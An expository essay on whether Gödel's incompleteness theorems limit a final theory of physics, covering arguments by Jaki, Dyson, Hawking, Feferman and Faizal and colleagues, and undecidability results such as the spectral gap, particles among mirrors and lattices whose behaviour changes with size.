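Physicists state their laws in mathematics, and Gödel proved that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic settles every sentence in its language. Since the 1960s several writers have concluded that physics can never have a complete final theory, often called a "theory of everything". Their versions differ in detail but share these steps:

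1. Physical laws are mathematical.
2. A final theory would be a consistent formal system that contains the arithmetic of Q.
3. It would therefore leave some sentence unsettled.
4. That sentence states a fact about nature.
5. So no final theory is complete.

Step 3 follows from step 2 by Gödel's first theorem. The other steps can be disputed, and so can the meaning of "complete" in the conclusion.

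### Jaki, Dyson and Hawking

Stanley Jaki, a Benedictine priest and historian of physics, published an early version of this argument, based on Gödel's second theorem, in his 1966 book *The Relevance of Physics*. Jaki explains in *A Late Awakening to Gödel in Physics* that any advanced physical theory includes arithmetic, so it cannot prove its own consistency. He concluded that at least the mathematical part of a final theory could never count as necessarily true. Some physicists hoped for a theory showing that the universe could not have been otherwise, but Jaki wanted to defend the view that the universe depends on God and might have been different.

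At a 1976 conference, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann told an audience of two thousand that he would have a final theory of fundamental particles within three months, or certainly within three years. Jaki replied that Gell-Mann could never be sure it was final, because of Gödel's theorem. By Jaki's account, Gell-Mann had not heard of the theorem and asked whose it was. A month later Jaki learned that Gell-Mann was telling audiences that nobody could formulate a final theory. Jaki thought this went too far. He believed physicists might well find a theory that explains every known phenomenon, but they could not know rigorously that it was final.

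Jaki is right that physicists could not be certain that a theory is final, but Gödel's theorem is not the reason. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reassurance, since inconsistent theories can prove theirs too. Consistency is also much weaker than truth. Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometries are all consistent, yet they cannot all describe the space we live in. Whether a theory is final depends on whether future experiments will find something it does not cover, and no mathematical proof could rule that out. Jaki adds that, even without Gödel's theorem, no theory can guarantee that nothing essentially new remains to be discovered.

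The physicist Freeman Dyson first expressed the idea as a hope, writing that he would be disappointed if a finite set of equations could describe all of physical reality (quoted by Stöltzner in *Gödel and the Theory of Everything*). In a 2004 review of a book by the physicist Brian Greene, he argued that the laws of physics are a finite set of rules that include the rules for doing mathematics, so Gödel's theorem applies to them and physics is inexhaustible.

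Stephen Hawking once suggested that physicists might soon find a final theory. In *Godel and the End of Physics*, a lecture for the centenary of the physicist Paul Dirac, Hawking (2002) said he had changed his mind. His doubts began with M-theory, a collection of theories that seem to describe the same physics but each work only under certain conditions. Nobody had found a single formulation that works under all conditions. Hawking wondered whether any finite number of statements could describe the universe, and said that this reminded him of Gödel's theorem. The resemblance is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns fully formulated systems.

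Hawking also argued directly that if some mathematical results are unprovable, some physical problems are unpredictable, because on the positivist view of science a physical theory is a mathematical model. He gave more weight to a separate argument, that observers and their theories are part of the universe. Kiefer's version depends instead on whether space-time is continuous.

Gödel did not draw any of these conclusions. In *Gödel and Physics*, the cosmologist John Barrow repeats a story that the physicist John Wheeler once asked Gödel how his theorem was connected with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and that Gödel became angry and threw Wheeler out of his office. Barrow also observes that people who accept the argument react to it in opposite ways. Dyson welcomed the theorem as a guarantee that science would never end, while Jaki took it as a barrier to understanding the universe.

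### Would a final theory meet Gödel's conditions?

Gödel's theorem applies only to formal systems that contain enough arithmetic, and a theory can use a great deal of mathematics without being such a system. So physical laws can be mathematical, as few people would deny, without the theorem applying to them. Gödel himself held that laws of nature without mathematics imply as little about experience as mathematics does without laws of nature.

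Present-day physics is not a single formal system. Stöltzner describes it as a set of levels, from atoms up to the hoped-for theory of everything, and argues that physicists can rarely deduce one level from another alone. They usually have to add measured constants, approximations or facts about particular circumstances. A final theory might remove this untidiness, but even Steven Weinberg, a leading advocate of such a theory, admitted that it would be foolhardy to assume we know the terms in which physicists will state it. If no machine could list the laws of nature, as Hawking's doubts about a finite description might suggest, they would be out of reach for that reason, and Gödel's theorem would not apply to them.

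The condition about arithmetic is more interesting, because large parts of mathematics do not meet it.

| Theory | Can a list of axioms settle every sentence? |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic modulo 10 | yes |
| Whole numbers with addition only | yes |
| Whole numbers with multiplication only | yes |
| Whole numbers with addition and multiplication | no |
| Real numbers with addition, multiplication and "less than" | yes |
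| The same theory of real numbers with the sine function added | no |

Arithmetic modulo 10 has only the numbers 0 to 9, so one can settle any sentence by checking every case. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition only, is complete even though it has infinitely many numbers. In it one can state that every number is even or odd: for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1. It also allows multiplication by any fixed number, since 3x is x + x + x. But no formula in this language expresses the product of two variables, so one cannot define "prime", state Goldbach's conjecture or decode Gödel's numbers by factoring them.

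The real numbers include whole numbers, fractions and irrational numbers such as √2. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that their elementary theory is complete, although it has both addition and multiplication. Gödel's theorem does not apply to it because no formula in its language is true of the whole numbers and false of all other real numbers. The numbers that satisfy a formula with one variable, such as x² = 2 or x³ > x, always form a finite collection of single points and intervals, whereas the whole numbers are infinitely many separate points. Elementary Euclidean geometry is also complete, because it can be translated into this theory using coordinates. Barrow adds that the same holds for the non-Euclidean geometries of curved surfaces.

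Some of physics could be stated within a complete theory of this kind. Without air resistance, a thrown ball follows a curve of the form y = ax − bx², and Tarski's theory settles whether it clears a given wall. Most physical laws need a more expressive theory. Maxwell's equations, for example, describe electric and magnetic fields, which are functions of position and time, and statements in Tarski's theory can cover all real numbers but not all functions.

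Adding even one function to the theory of real numbers can make it incomplete. The sine function, which describes an ideal spring oscillating for ever, is zero at exactly the multiples of π, so a whole number can be defined as a value of x for which sin(πx) = 0. The theory then contains whole numbers with both addition and multiplication, and Gödel's theorem applies. If the theory covers only a limited number of oscillations, however, it defines only finitely many whole numbers in this way.

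A final theory written in the usual mathematics of physics would therefore very probably meet Gödel's conditions. Physicists could avoid those conditions only by restricting what the theory can express, for instance to a bounded stretch of space and time with finitely many possible states. Even then, some questions would be unanswerable in practice. Barrow notes that deciding a geometrical statement of n symbols can take up to e^(eⁿ) steps. For ten symbols this is about 10^9565 steps, and fewer than 10^27 nanoseconds have passed since the universe began to expand.

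### Hawking's wooden blocks

Hawking used Goldbach's conjecture to illustrate the link between unprovable mathematics and physics. He considered the problem of dividing an even number of wooden blocks into two piles, neither of which can be arranged as a rectangle. A single row does not count as a rectangle, so each pile must contain a prime number of blocks. Twenty blocks, for example, can be divided into piles of 7 and 13. Goldbach's conjecture implies that such a division is always possible if there are more than two blocks.

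Goldbach's conjecture is still open, and the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) includes it in a 2026 list of big problems that mathematicians generally regard as out of reach of current methods. There has been progress on a weaker statement, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers which each have an odd number of prime factors. Goldbach's conjecture implies this because a prime has one prime factor, but the weaker statement also allows numbers such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. In 2024 the mathematician Alexander Mangerel proved it for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in September 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*, that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved the weaker statement without either restriction and that the proof checker Lean had verified the proof. The original conjecture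 was still unproved in December 2026, when Karazoupis showed in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that Lean would also accept a misleading imitation of it.

An open problem is not necessarily independent of the usual axioms, and there is no evidence that Goldbach's conjecture is. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, people speculated that it was so hard because it was independent of Peano arithmetic. The logician Solomon Feferman uses this case as a warning in *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2006), pointing out that the theorem turned out to be true and that a purely arithmetical proof may still exist. He adds that, at the time, nobody had shown any unsolved problem of this kind to be independent of Peano arithmetic.

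But suppose a final theory did leave Goldbach's conjecture unsettled. Like any independent universal sentence, the conjecture would be true, so every pile with an even number of blocks greater than two would divide into two piles of prime size. The theory would also prove this for each particular pile, since the possible divisions can be checked one by one. It would fail to prove only the generalisation, which covers infinitely many piles, nearly all too large to build.

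Hawking saw part of this difficulty. The blocks are his most quoted example of how Gödel's theorem limits physics, but he said immediately afterwards that they were not an example of the kind of unpredictability he meant, since a finite number of trials settles the question for any given number of blocks. He then turned to his argument about observers inside the universe.

### Is the unsettled sentence about nature?

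Feferman had already challenged step 4 in July 2004, when The New York Review of Books published his letter about Dyson's review. He accepted that a consistent formal system S containing the laws of physics and arithmetic would leave some arithmetical sentences unsettled. But he wrote that "this tells us nothing about the specifically physical laws encapsulated in S," which could still be complete.

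To illustrate his point, suppose that a theory consists of Peano arithmetic and one physical law, that a lamp is on at every even second and off at every odd second. The theory settles whether the lamp is on at any given second. It also has a Gödel sentence that it does not settle, but this sentence is about numbers, so nobody would conclude that the theory leaves out a fact about the lamp. Feferman cites a similar remark by the logician Torkel Franzén, who wrote that Gödel's theorem does not rule out a complete theory of "stars, ghosts and cats", provided that what we say about them cannot be interpreted as statements about the natural numbers.

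Franzén's proviso is important because some physical statements can be interpreted as statements about numbers. Suppose an ideal machine checks one text per second and turns the lamp on if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in the theory. The statement that the lamp will stay off for ever is then also a statement about numbers. If the theory describes the machine, it can still be used to work out whether the lamp is on at any given second. But if the theory is consistent, it cannot prove that the lamp will stay off for ever, because it would then prove its own consistency.

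Gödel noticed this connection. In an unpublished text that Stöltzner quotes, he observed that Goldbach's conjecture implies a law about how a computing machine will behave. He suggested that if mathematicians could not settle the conjecture, people might have to establish the law by induction from experience, as they do with other laws of nature. This example supports step 4 better than the wooden blocks do, because it involves a definite physical process and a question about its whole future.

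Feferman's objection still holds for the laws themselves. The machine's laws determine what happens at every step, so the theory isn't missing any laws. It lacks only a proof of a statement about infinitely many steps. That statement also describes an idealised machine, since no real machine runs forever or has unlimited memory.

Feferman's second objection was that physicists seldom need advanced number theory and rely mainly on analysis, algebra and geometry. All of this mathematics fits inside ZFC, and he saw no evidence that physics would ever need anything stronger. In fact, he argued that much weaker systems are enough. This shows that incompleteness has not held physicists back so far, but they might still ask a question that ZFC cannot settle, because a question can be stated in ordinary mathematics and still be independent of ZFC.

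Feferman agreed with Dyson that science is inexhaustible, but for another reason. Any set of axioms has infinitely many consequences, and at any time people have proved only finitely many of them. In his view, progress depends far more on ingenuity in using accepted principles than on finding new ones. Dyson replied in the same issue of The New York Review of Books. He did not defend his argument, and he thanked Feferman for showing that one need not rely on Gödel to believe science will never run out of questions.

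### Finding the laws and predicting their results

Barrow takes a position between Dyson's and Feferman's. He sees no reason to expect incompleteness to hinder the search for the laws of nature, but expects it to limit what physicists can deduce about the outcomes of those laws. For example, someone could know every law that governs the machine with the lamp, and its exact starting state, and still be unable to prove what it will never do.

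The conclusion that no final theory is complete uses "complete" in the logical sense, in which a theory proves or disproves every sentence in its language. Physicists usually mean something else by the word. Weinberg wanted a theory so rigid that any small change would make it absurd, and from which one could calculate every constant of nature. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because a theory could fix all its constants and still leave some sentence about whole numbers unsettled.

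Hawking defined a complete set of laws as one that would let us predict the future to any desired accuracy, given the state of the universe at one time. In quantum theory this means predicting the wave function, which gives the probabilities of different results. The machine's laws meet the equivalent standard because they predict its state at any given second. Incompleteness appears only in questions about all seconds at once. So a final theory that contains a Gödel sentence may still be complete in Hawking's sense.

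As a possible exception, Gödel wrote that predicting even a single observation may require general mathematical laws if its result depends on infinitely many physical elements. In that case a finite calculation might not be enough. Whether such cases occur depends on the particular physical model and cannot be determined from Gödel's theorem alone.

### From Gödel sentences to black holes

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) reach a much stronger conclusion in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They argue that no algorithm could generate all the truths of physics, and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation.

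Faizal and colleagues begin with a formal system for quantum gravity, the theory that physicists hope will combine quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. The system's language has symbols for quantum states, fields, curvature and causal relations. It also has a list of axioms, from which space-time is derived using the ordinary rules of inference. They require the system to be consistent, contain arithmetic and account for all physical phenomena.

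No such system exists yet. Faizal and colleagues point to string theory and loop quantum gravity, two research programmes in quantum gravity, as evidence that one could meet the requirements. They argue that both contain arithmetic because both reproduce the calculations of established physics. Reproducing calculations is not enough to show this, since Tarski's theory also allows many calculations with numbers and is complete. Still, a theory that uses the normal mathematics of physics would probably contain enough arithmetic, so the first stage of their argument is plausible.

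The next stage is the weakest. Gödel's theorem implies that the system cannot prove some true sentences. Faizal and colleagues then write that these sentences correspond to "empirically meaningful facts", such as specific microstates of black holes (microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside). But a Gödel sentence is about numbers that code proofs. To derive the correspondence with black holes, they would need a translation like Matiyasevich's, which turns questions about programs into questions about equations, and they do not provide one.

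Their definition of truth does not close the gap either. They count a sentence of their system as true if it holds in the structure of the natural numbers. That structure contains no fields or black holes, so the definition makes sense only for the arithmetical part of the language. There is also an ordinary reason, unrelated to Gödel's theorems, why we might not be able to work out from a theory which microstate a particular black hole is in. We cannot calculate where the Moon is tonight from Newton's laws alone, because we also need to know where it was at some earlier time.

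Faizal and colleagues also rely on Chaitin's theorem, which they misstate. They say that a formal system cannot decide any sentence whose complexity is above a certain limit. Popular accounts make the same mistake, but the theorem limits only proofs that a particular string has high complexity. It implies that a theory could not prove that a long description of a microstate cannot be shortened much, but it does not prevent the theory from deriving that description.

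### An added truth predicate

Tarski proved that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. If it had a formula True(x) that worked for every sentence, Gödel's method would give a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is not true, which is a contradiction. Faizal and colleagues therefore add a truth predicate T from outside the formal system, with axioms that no machine could list. They call the enlarged system a "Meta-Theory of Everything" and write that T certifies every Gödel sentence of the original system.

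This conflicts with one of their own conditions, which is that any sentence T certifies must be true in every structure that satisfies the original axioms. By Gödel's completeness theorem, the original system already proves every such sentence. The system does not prove the Gödel sentence, so under this condition T cannot certify the Gödel sentence.

One could repair the definition by requiring only that the sentences be true in the intended structure. The enlarged theory would then resemble the system whose axioms are all the true sentences of arithmetic, which is complete but useless for checking proofs. Calling the result a theory would not give physicists a new way to learn about black holes.

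Faizal and colleagues answer that human understanding can go beyond algorithms. They base this on an argument that the philosopher John Lucas published in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed. Suppose a formal system F captures everything a human mathematician can prove. F cannot prove its Gödel sentence G, but the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. Lucas and Penrose conclude that no formal system captures human mathematical ability.

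The standard objection is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. There are good grounds for believing that a familiar system such as Peano arithmetic is consistent. But if a system were complicated enough to reproduce all of a person's mathematical reasoning, that person might have no way of telling whether it was consistent. Lucas and Penrose assume that a human being could always tell, which is close to what they set out to prove.

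Even if their argument succeeded, it would be about people's knowledge of arithmetic and would not connect Gödel sentences with microstates. Penrose uses it to argue that explaining the mind will require new physics. Feferman notes that, as far as he knows, Penrose does not claim that Gödel's theorem limits the search for this new physics.

### Proving and running

Faizal and colleagues conclude from the enlarged theory that the universe is "definitely not a simulation", and that the idea is logically impossible rather than merely unlikely. They reason that any computer simulation follows an algorithm, so at best it could reproduce the part of physics that their original formal system covers, without the truths that T adds.

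Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that this argument confuses what a system can prove with what a computer can run. His example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

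These rules are enough to build a working computer inside the grid, so no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually settle down. Yet anyone can compute the next step of a finite pattern by counting neighbours, without working out how the pattern will end. If the pattern never settles down, the program running the game keeps going, whether or not anyone can prove that the pattern never settles.

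The same is true of arithmetical facts in a simulated world. Suppose its inhabitants build a machine to search for a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the machine will not find one. This follows from the steps carried out by the computer running the simulation, so the programmers do not have to add it separately.

Redden argues that unprovable truths would prevent a simulation only if nature had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. That would be hypercomputation, a process that computes something no Turing machine can, and he knows of no evidence that such processes exist. He appeals to the Church–Turing thesis for support, but that thesis is about what people can compute by following rules, not what physical processes can do. His main objection does not depend on the thesis, because Faizal and colleagues made the positive claim and gave no example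 of a physical process that a computer could not imitate.

Redden's reply does not show that a computer could simulate our universe. The laws of nature might be uncomputable, and evidence for this would have to come from physics. The undecidability results that Faizal and colleagues cite as empirical support are mathematical theorems about idealised models, many of them infinitely large, so they do not provide such evidence.

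## Undecidable questions about physical models

Since the 1980s physicists and mathematicians have proved that many questions about physical models are undecidable. According to Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, most of the proofs follow Turing, who simulated one machine inside another. Researchers design a version of the model whose parts act as a computer, so that the model has some long-run property, such as a particle eventually reaching a certain region, if and only if the computer's program halts. An algorithm that could detect this property in every case would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

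The physicist Yuji Tachikawa (2022) points out in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* that undecidability is easier to prove, and less surprising, for a broad class of models. Classical mechanics as a whole includes every mechanical computer, so it obviously gives rise to undecidable questions. The interesting results concern models that look too simple to compute anything.

### A particle among mirrors

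In 1990 Cristopher Moore described a computer that consists of one particle bouncing between flat and parabolic mirrors in a closed box. The particle's position stores the whole tape of a Turing machine. In outline, two binary numbers between 0 and 1 can encode the tape. For example, x = 0.1011… lists the symbols from the scanned square rightwards, and y = 0.001… lists those to its left, starting with the nearest. Moving one square to the right transfers the first digit of x to the front of y, which gives x = 0.011… and y = 0.1001…. Geometrically, this doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in the other, which suitably shaped mirrors can do. The particle reaches a certain region of the box if and only if the machine halts.

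Moore's question is undecidable even when the particle's starting position is known exactly. This differs from chaos, in which a small error in measuring the starting position grows until the forecast is useless. Given the exact starting position, one can calculate where Moore's particle will be after a million bounces, but no algorithm can tell, for every starting position, whether the particle will ever reach the region. Toby Cubitt, who works on such problems at University College London, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that even with "God's view" of a system, "you still can't predict what it's going to do," which is too strong for Moore's particle. As in Barrow's distinction between laws and outcomes, the laws are fully known and only a question about the entire future is undecidable.

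### The spectral gap

The best-known result of this kind concerns quantum materials at low temperatures. A quantum system of limited size can have only certain energies. Its lowest-energy state is called the ground state, and the spectral gap is the difference between that energy and the next one up. Much of a material's behaviour near absolute zero depends on whether a gap remains as the sample gets larger. If the gap remains, distant parts of the material are nearly independent. If it closes, the material can change phase.

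Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no algorithm can determine, for every material of a certain simple type, whether it has a spectral gap.

Their model is a square lattice with L particles along each side. Each particle has d basic states and interacts only with its nearest neighbours, and the interactions are the same everywhere. Three finite tables of numbers therefore describe the whole lattice: one for neighbours in a row, one for neighbours in a column and one for single particles. If E₀(L) and E₁(L) are the two lowest energies, the gap is

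Δ(L) = E₁(L) − E₀(L).

The question is what happens to Δ(L) as L grows without limit. Cubitt and colleagues call a system gapped if it has a single ground state and Δ(L) stays above some fixed positive number for all large L. They call it gapless if, in the limit, the possible energies form a continuous band starting at the ground state. Some systems fit neither definition, but they proved that telling gapped systems from gapless ones is undecidable even if every system is either gapless or has a gap of at least 1, in units where the strongest interaction is 1.

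The proof uses a recipe that turns any whole number n into a set of interactions. The resulting lattice is gapped if a fixed universal Turing machine halts on input n, and gapless if the machine runs for ever.

### How the lattice encodes a program

The number of basic states d is the same for every n, so the input n has to be encoded in the strength of the interactions. Cubitt and colleagues write the binary digits of n after the point to get a fraction φ. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, which gives φ = 0.101, or 5/8. One of the interaction tables contains the number e^(iπφ), which represents a rotation by the angle πφ. Phase estimation, a standard quantum algorithm, can read off this angle. It usually gives an approximation, but it recovers the digits of φ exactly if there are finitely many and the algorithm has room for all of them. The universal machine then takes those digits as its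 input.

A computation takes place in time, whereas a ground state does not change. To get round this, Cubitt and colleagues used an idea of the physicist Richard Feynman, which is to put every step of the computation into one quantum state. If ψₜ describes the machine after t steps, the state is

(|0⟩|ψ₀⟩ + |1⟩|ψ₁⟩ + … + |T−1⟩|ψ_(T−1)⟩) / √T,

where |t⟩ acts as a clock reading. It is like a strip of film with all its frames visible at once. The interactions add energy to any state in which one frame does not follow from the last by the machine's rules, so the state of lowest energy is a correct record of the run. Daniel Gottesman and Sandy Irani had already shown how to do this for a row of particles with identical interactions between neighbours.

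A further term adds energy if the machine reaches its halting condition. With only one computer in the lattice, this energy shrinks as the row gets longer, and the energy per particle tends to zero whether or not the machine halts. The lattice therefore needs many copies of the computer. They also need tapes of every length, because nobody can know in advance how much tape a program will use before it halts.

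Tilings provide these copies. A Wang tile is a square with a colour on each edge, and two tiles may lie side by side only if their touching edges match. In the corresponding lattice model, each basic state of a particle stands for a tile and every mismatch adds energy, so the energy is zero exactly when all the tiles match. In 1971 Raphael Robinson found a set of tiles that can cover the plane only in a pattern that never repeats as a whole. The pattern contains squares of side 4, 16, 64, 256 and so on, and squares of each size occur at regular intervals. Cubitt and colleagues placed a copy of the computer along one edge of every square, with the edge as its tape.

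Suppose the program needs an edge of 1,000 particles to halt. Every square of side 1,024 or more contains a run that halts, and each such run adds a little energy. The number of these squares grows in proportion to the area of the lattice, so the total energy grows without limit. If the program never halts, no square adds this energy. Edges too short to hold the digits of n can give misleading results, but their contribution can be calculated and subtracted. A misplaced tile could also remove some of the halting energy by disrupting nearby computers, but Cubitt and colleagues proved that each mismatch affects only a limited area and adds more energy than it removes.

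The last step turns this difference in energy into a difference in the gap. Cubitt and colleagues combined the computing lattice with a gapless system and gave each particle one extra basic state. When all the particles are in the extra state, the energy is exactly 0. If the program halts, the energy of the computing part rises without limit and raises the continuous band of the gapless system with it. The lattice is then gapped, because it has one state at 0 and no others below 1. If the program never halts, the band stays at the bottom and the lattice is gapless.

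Cubitt and colleagues could make other low-temperature properties undecidable in the same way by replacing the gapless system with a different one. They noted that the models are highly artificial and that d is so large that they did not estimate it. They did not know whether the result survives small changes to the interactions or extends to more natural materials.

### Which lattices have an independent gap

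The theorem also has a version for single lattices: for any consistent formal system that covers ordinary mathematics, there are some lattices that the system can neither prove nor disprove to be gapped. Cubitt and colleagues write that their methods cannot identify these lattices. For ZFC, however, their construction can produce one if the input describes a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. The resulting lattice is gapless if and only if ZFC is consistent, so anyone who accepts that ZFC is consistent can conclude that the lattice is gapless.

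More generally, for any lattice made by this recipe, "this lattice is gapless" behaves like a universal arithmetical sentence, because it is true exactly when a particular program never halts. So if ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that such a lattice is gapless, the lattice is gapless.

None of this suggests that famous questions about particular materials are independent of the axioms. In 1983 Duncan Haldane conjectured that certain magnetic chains have a spectral gap. His conjecture was still unproven when Cubitt and colleagues published their theorem in 2015, but they did not claim that the theorem explained why.

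### One-dimensional chains

The proof for lattices does not work for a single line of particles. With finitely many kinds of tile, any long enough line must use some tile twice, and the stretch from one occurrence to the next can repeat forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether a set of tiles can fill a line, and no set can force a pattern like Robinson's. Physicists also had other reasons to expect chains to be simpler, including reliable numerical methods for chains with a gap.

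Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2018) nevertheless proved, in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension*, that the problem is undecidable for chains too. They replaced the tiles with a special particle state that marks a boundary. These markers divide the chain into segments, each containing a computer. Every segment lowers the energy slightly, and shorter segments lower it more. But if a computer runs out of tape before its program halts, the energy rises by more than the segment lowered it.

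Suppose again that the program needs 1,000 particles to halt. Shorter segments raise the energy, and longer ones lower it less than segments of 1,000 would. The chain therefore has the least energy when it is cut into segments of 1,000, each of which lowers the energy by a tiny amount. As the chain gets longer, these reductions add up without limit. They eventually bring a continuous band of energies below the ground state of a separate, gapped system that Bausch and colleagues had built into the chain. The chain is then gapless. If the program never halts, every segment raises the energy, the band stays above that ground state, and the chain is gapped.

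A halting program makes the lattice gapped but the chain gapless. If ZFC cannot decide whether one of these chains is gapped, the chain is gapped, whereas a lattice that ZFC cannot decide is gapless. The independent cases share only the fact that their programs never halt, so no common physical property sets them apart.

### Equilibrium, fluids and supersymmetry

Most large isolated systems settle into an equilibrium in which their earlier arrangement no longer matters. Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved that no algorithm can determine, for every quantum system, whether it will do so. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues report that this holds even for chains in which only neighbouring particles interact. The uncomputable quantity may be as simple as a single-particle property averaged over the chain and over a long time.

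Fluids can also simulate Turing machines. In 2016 the mathematician Terence Tao proposed using this to study whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with internal friction, allow a flow to become infinitely fast in a finite time. *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2021) describes a frictionless flow that can simulate a Turing machine. The flow is steady, so the velocity at each place never changes, and the path of a drifting speck carries out the computation, much as with Moore's particle. No algorithm can decide in every case whether the speck will enter a given region. This flow fills a curved space, the three-dimensional sphere, with distances chosen to make the construction work. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) gives a version in ordinary space, and *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*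 (2025) extends the idea to steady flows with friction. Since a steady flow never speeds up, these examples do not answer Tao's question.

Tachikawa's example concerns supersymmetry, a hypothetical symmetry between the particles of matter and those that carry forces. A theory "breaks" supersymmetry if its state of lowest energy lacks the symmetry. Tachikawa wrote down theories with two space-time dimensions in which the symmetry survives only if certain fields take whole-number values that solve a given polynomial equation. A sine term forces the values to be whole numbers, and another term forces them to solve the equation. By Matiyasevich's theorem, no algorithm can tell in every case whether such a solution exists. One of the theories breaks supersymmetry exactly if ZFC is consistent. Tachikawa does not claim great importance for the result. Theories of this type allow a wide choice of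 functions, which makes it easy to encode equations in them. He did not know whether the same could be done with the four-dimensional theories that particle physicists normally use, which allow only polynomials of low degree.

### Where the infinity enters

Perales-Eceiza and colleagues stress that undecidability is a property of the mathematical model of a physical system, not of the system itself. Each of the questions depends on something infinite, as all undecidable problems do.

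| Model | Question that no algorithm answers in every case | What is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Particle among mirrors | Will it ever reach a given region? | Time, and precision of the position |
| Quantum lattice or chain | Is there a gap in the limit? | Number of particles |
| Quantum chain left alone | Will it reach equilibrium? | Time and number of particles |
| Steady fluid flow | Will a drifting speck ever enter a given region? | Time, and precision of the position |
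| Supersymmetric theory | Does it break supersymmetry? | Whole numbers that might solve the equation |

Making space discrete would not be enough to remove the infinity, since Cubitt's lattice is already discrete.

A real sample has finitely many atoms, and measuring its spectral gap will always give some result. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues add that the measurement would not solve a problem that mathematics cannot, because the sample differs from the infinite model.

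In 2024 James Purcell, Zhi Li and Cubitt constructed a model that changes phase when one of its parameters reaches Chaitin's constant, the probability that a universal machine halts on a randomly chosen program. No algorithm can compute the digits of this number. Anyone who knew its first 1,000 binary digits could work out which programs of up to 1,000 bits halt. A physicist could not obtain these digits by measuring where the phase changes, because the change is perfectly sharp only in an infinite system, and the material would have to follow the model's equations to 1,000 binary digits, which is far more precise than any measurement.

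### A lattice that misleads small simulations

Physicists usually study infinite models by calculating what happens in small systems and extrapolating. The proof by Cubitt and colleagues implies that no such method works in every case. As their lattices grow, they can look gapless up to some size and then suddenly show a gap of 1. No algorithm can always compute that size from the interactions.

Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2015) worked out explicit examples with much simpler particles in *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions*. Each lattice combines two systems, and its ground state is that of whichever has the lower energy. One system is a pattern of coloured tiles whose ground state is classical, meaning that every particle has a definite state of its own. The other is the toric code, a quantum model with entangled particles and several ground states. The toric code's lowest energy is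 about 0 at every lattice size, while the tile pattern's is −1 up to a certain size and at least 1/2 beyond it. The lattice is therefore classical up to that size and a toric code beyond it.

With seven basic states per particle, the change occurs because the tiles form rows whose colours repeat every 3, 4 and 7 steps. These cycles realign after 84 steps, because 84 is the smallest number divisible by 3, 4 and 7, and produce a combination of colours that occurs nowhere earlier. The interactions add energy to this combination, so a lattice can avoid the extra energy only if its sides are at most 84.

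| Basic states per particle | Largest side with a classical ground state |
|---|---|
| 6 | 15 |
| 7 | 84 |
| 8 | 420 |
| 9 | about 3.3 × 10⁷ |
| 10 | about 5.2 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ |

The last two rows come from the longest-running machines in the busy beaver game. Each row of tiles records one step of the machine's run, and when the machine halts, the pattern cannot validly continue. A machine with q states needs particles with q + 4 basic states, and the pattern can fill a square whose side is at least the machine's running time divided by √2. The five-state busy beaver runs for 47,176,870 steps, so the value for nine basic states is about 33 million.

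A lattice with 33 million particles along each side would be about one centimetre wide if the particles were 0.3 nanometres apart, roughly the spacing of atoms in a crystal. A physicist who tested samples of one, two and five millimetres would find the same classical behaviour in each. Measuring the gap would not help the physicist predict the change either, because the gap stays constant until the change occurs.

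For ten basic states, the value in the table comes from the best six-state machine known at the time. It exceeds the number of atoms in a row across the observable universe, which is less than 10³⁷, so no sample could be large enough to show the change. In June 2025, mxdys found a six-state machine that runs far longer, which raises the threshold for this construction further.

For any given finite lattice, an algorithm can still find the ground state. According to Tachikawa, Emiliano Ippoliti and Sergio Caprara concluded from this, in a philosophical analysis of the theorem, that the undecidability of the infinite problem has no significance for finite systems. Tachikawa replied that the calculation is impossible in practice, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of particles. Even 225 particles with six basic states each have more than 10¹⁷⁵ joint states.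 This is true, but the same difficulty arises in many large quantum systems unrelated to undecidability. The sudden change at a certain size is a better answer to Ippoliti and Caprara, because it affects finite lattices and would mislead even someone with unlimited computing power who stopped just below that size.

### Noise

The models differ greatly in how well they withstand noise, and Moore's is extremely fragile. An error in the fiftieth binary digit of the particle's position becomes an error in the first digit after the machine has moved fifty squares in one direction, and the machine then reads the wrong symbol. Small disturbances constantly affect real particles, so such a machine would fail almost at once.

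The lattices that change with size are more robust. Bausch and colleagues proved that their classical behaviour below the threshold persists under sufficiently weak disturbances and at sufficiently low temperatures. If the gap corresponds to a temperature of 100 kelvin, the lattice with six basic states must be colder than about 5 kelvin and the one with nine colder than about 2 kelvin, which laboratories can easily reach. The required temperature is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the threshold size. For ten basic states it is about 0.0006 kelvin, and with the six-state machine from 2025 it would be too close to absolute zero for any experiment.

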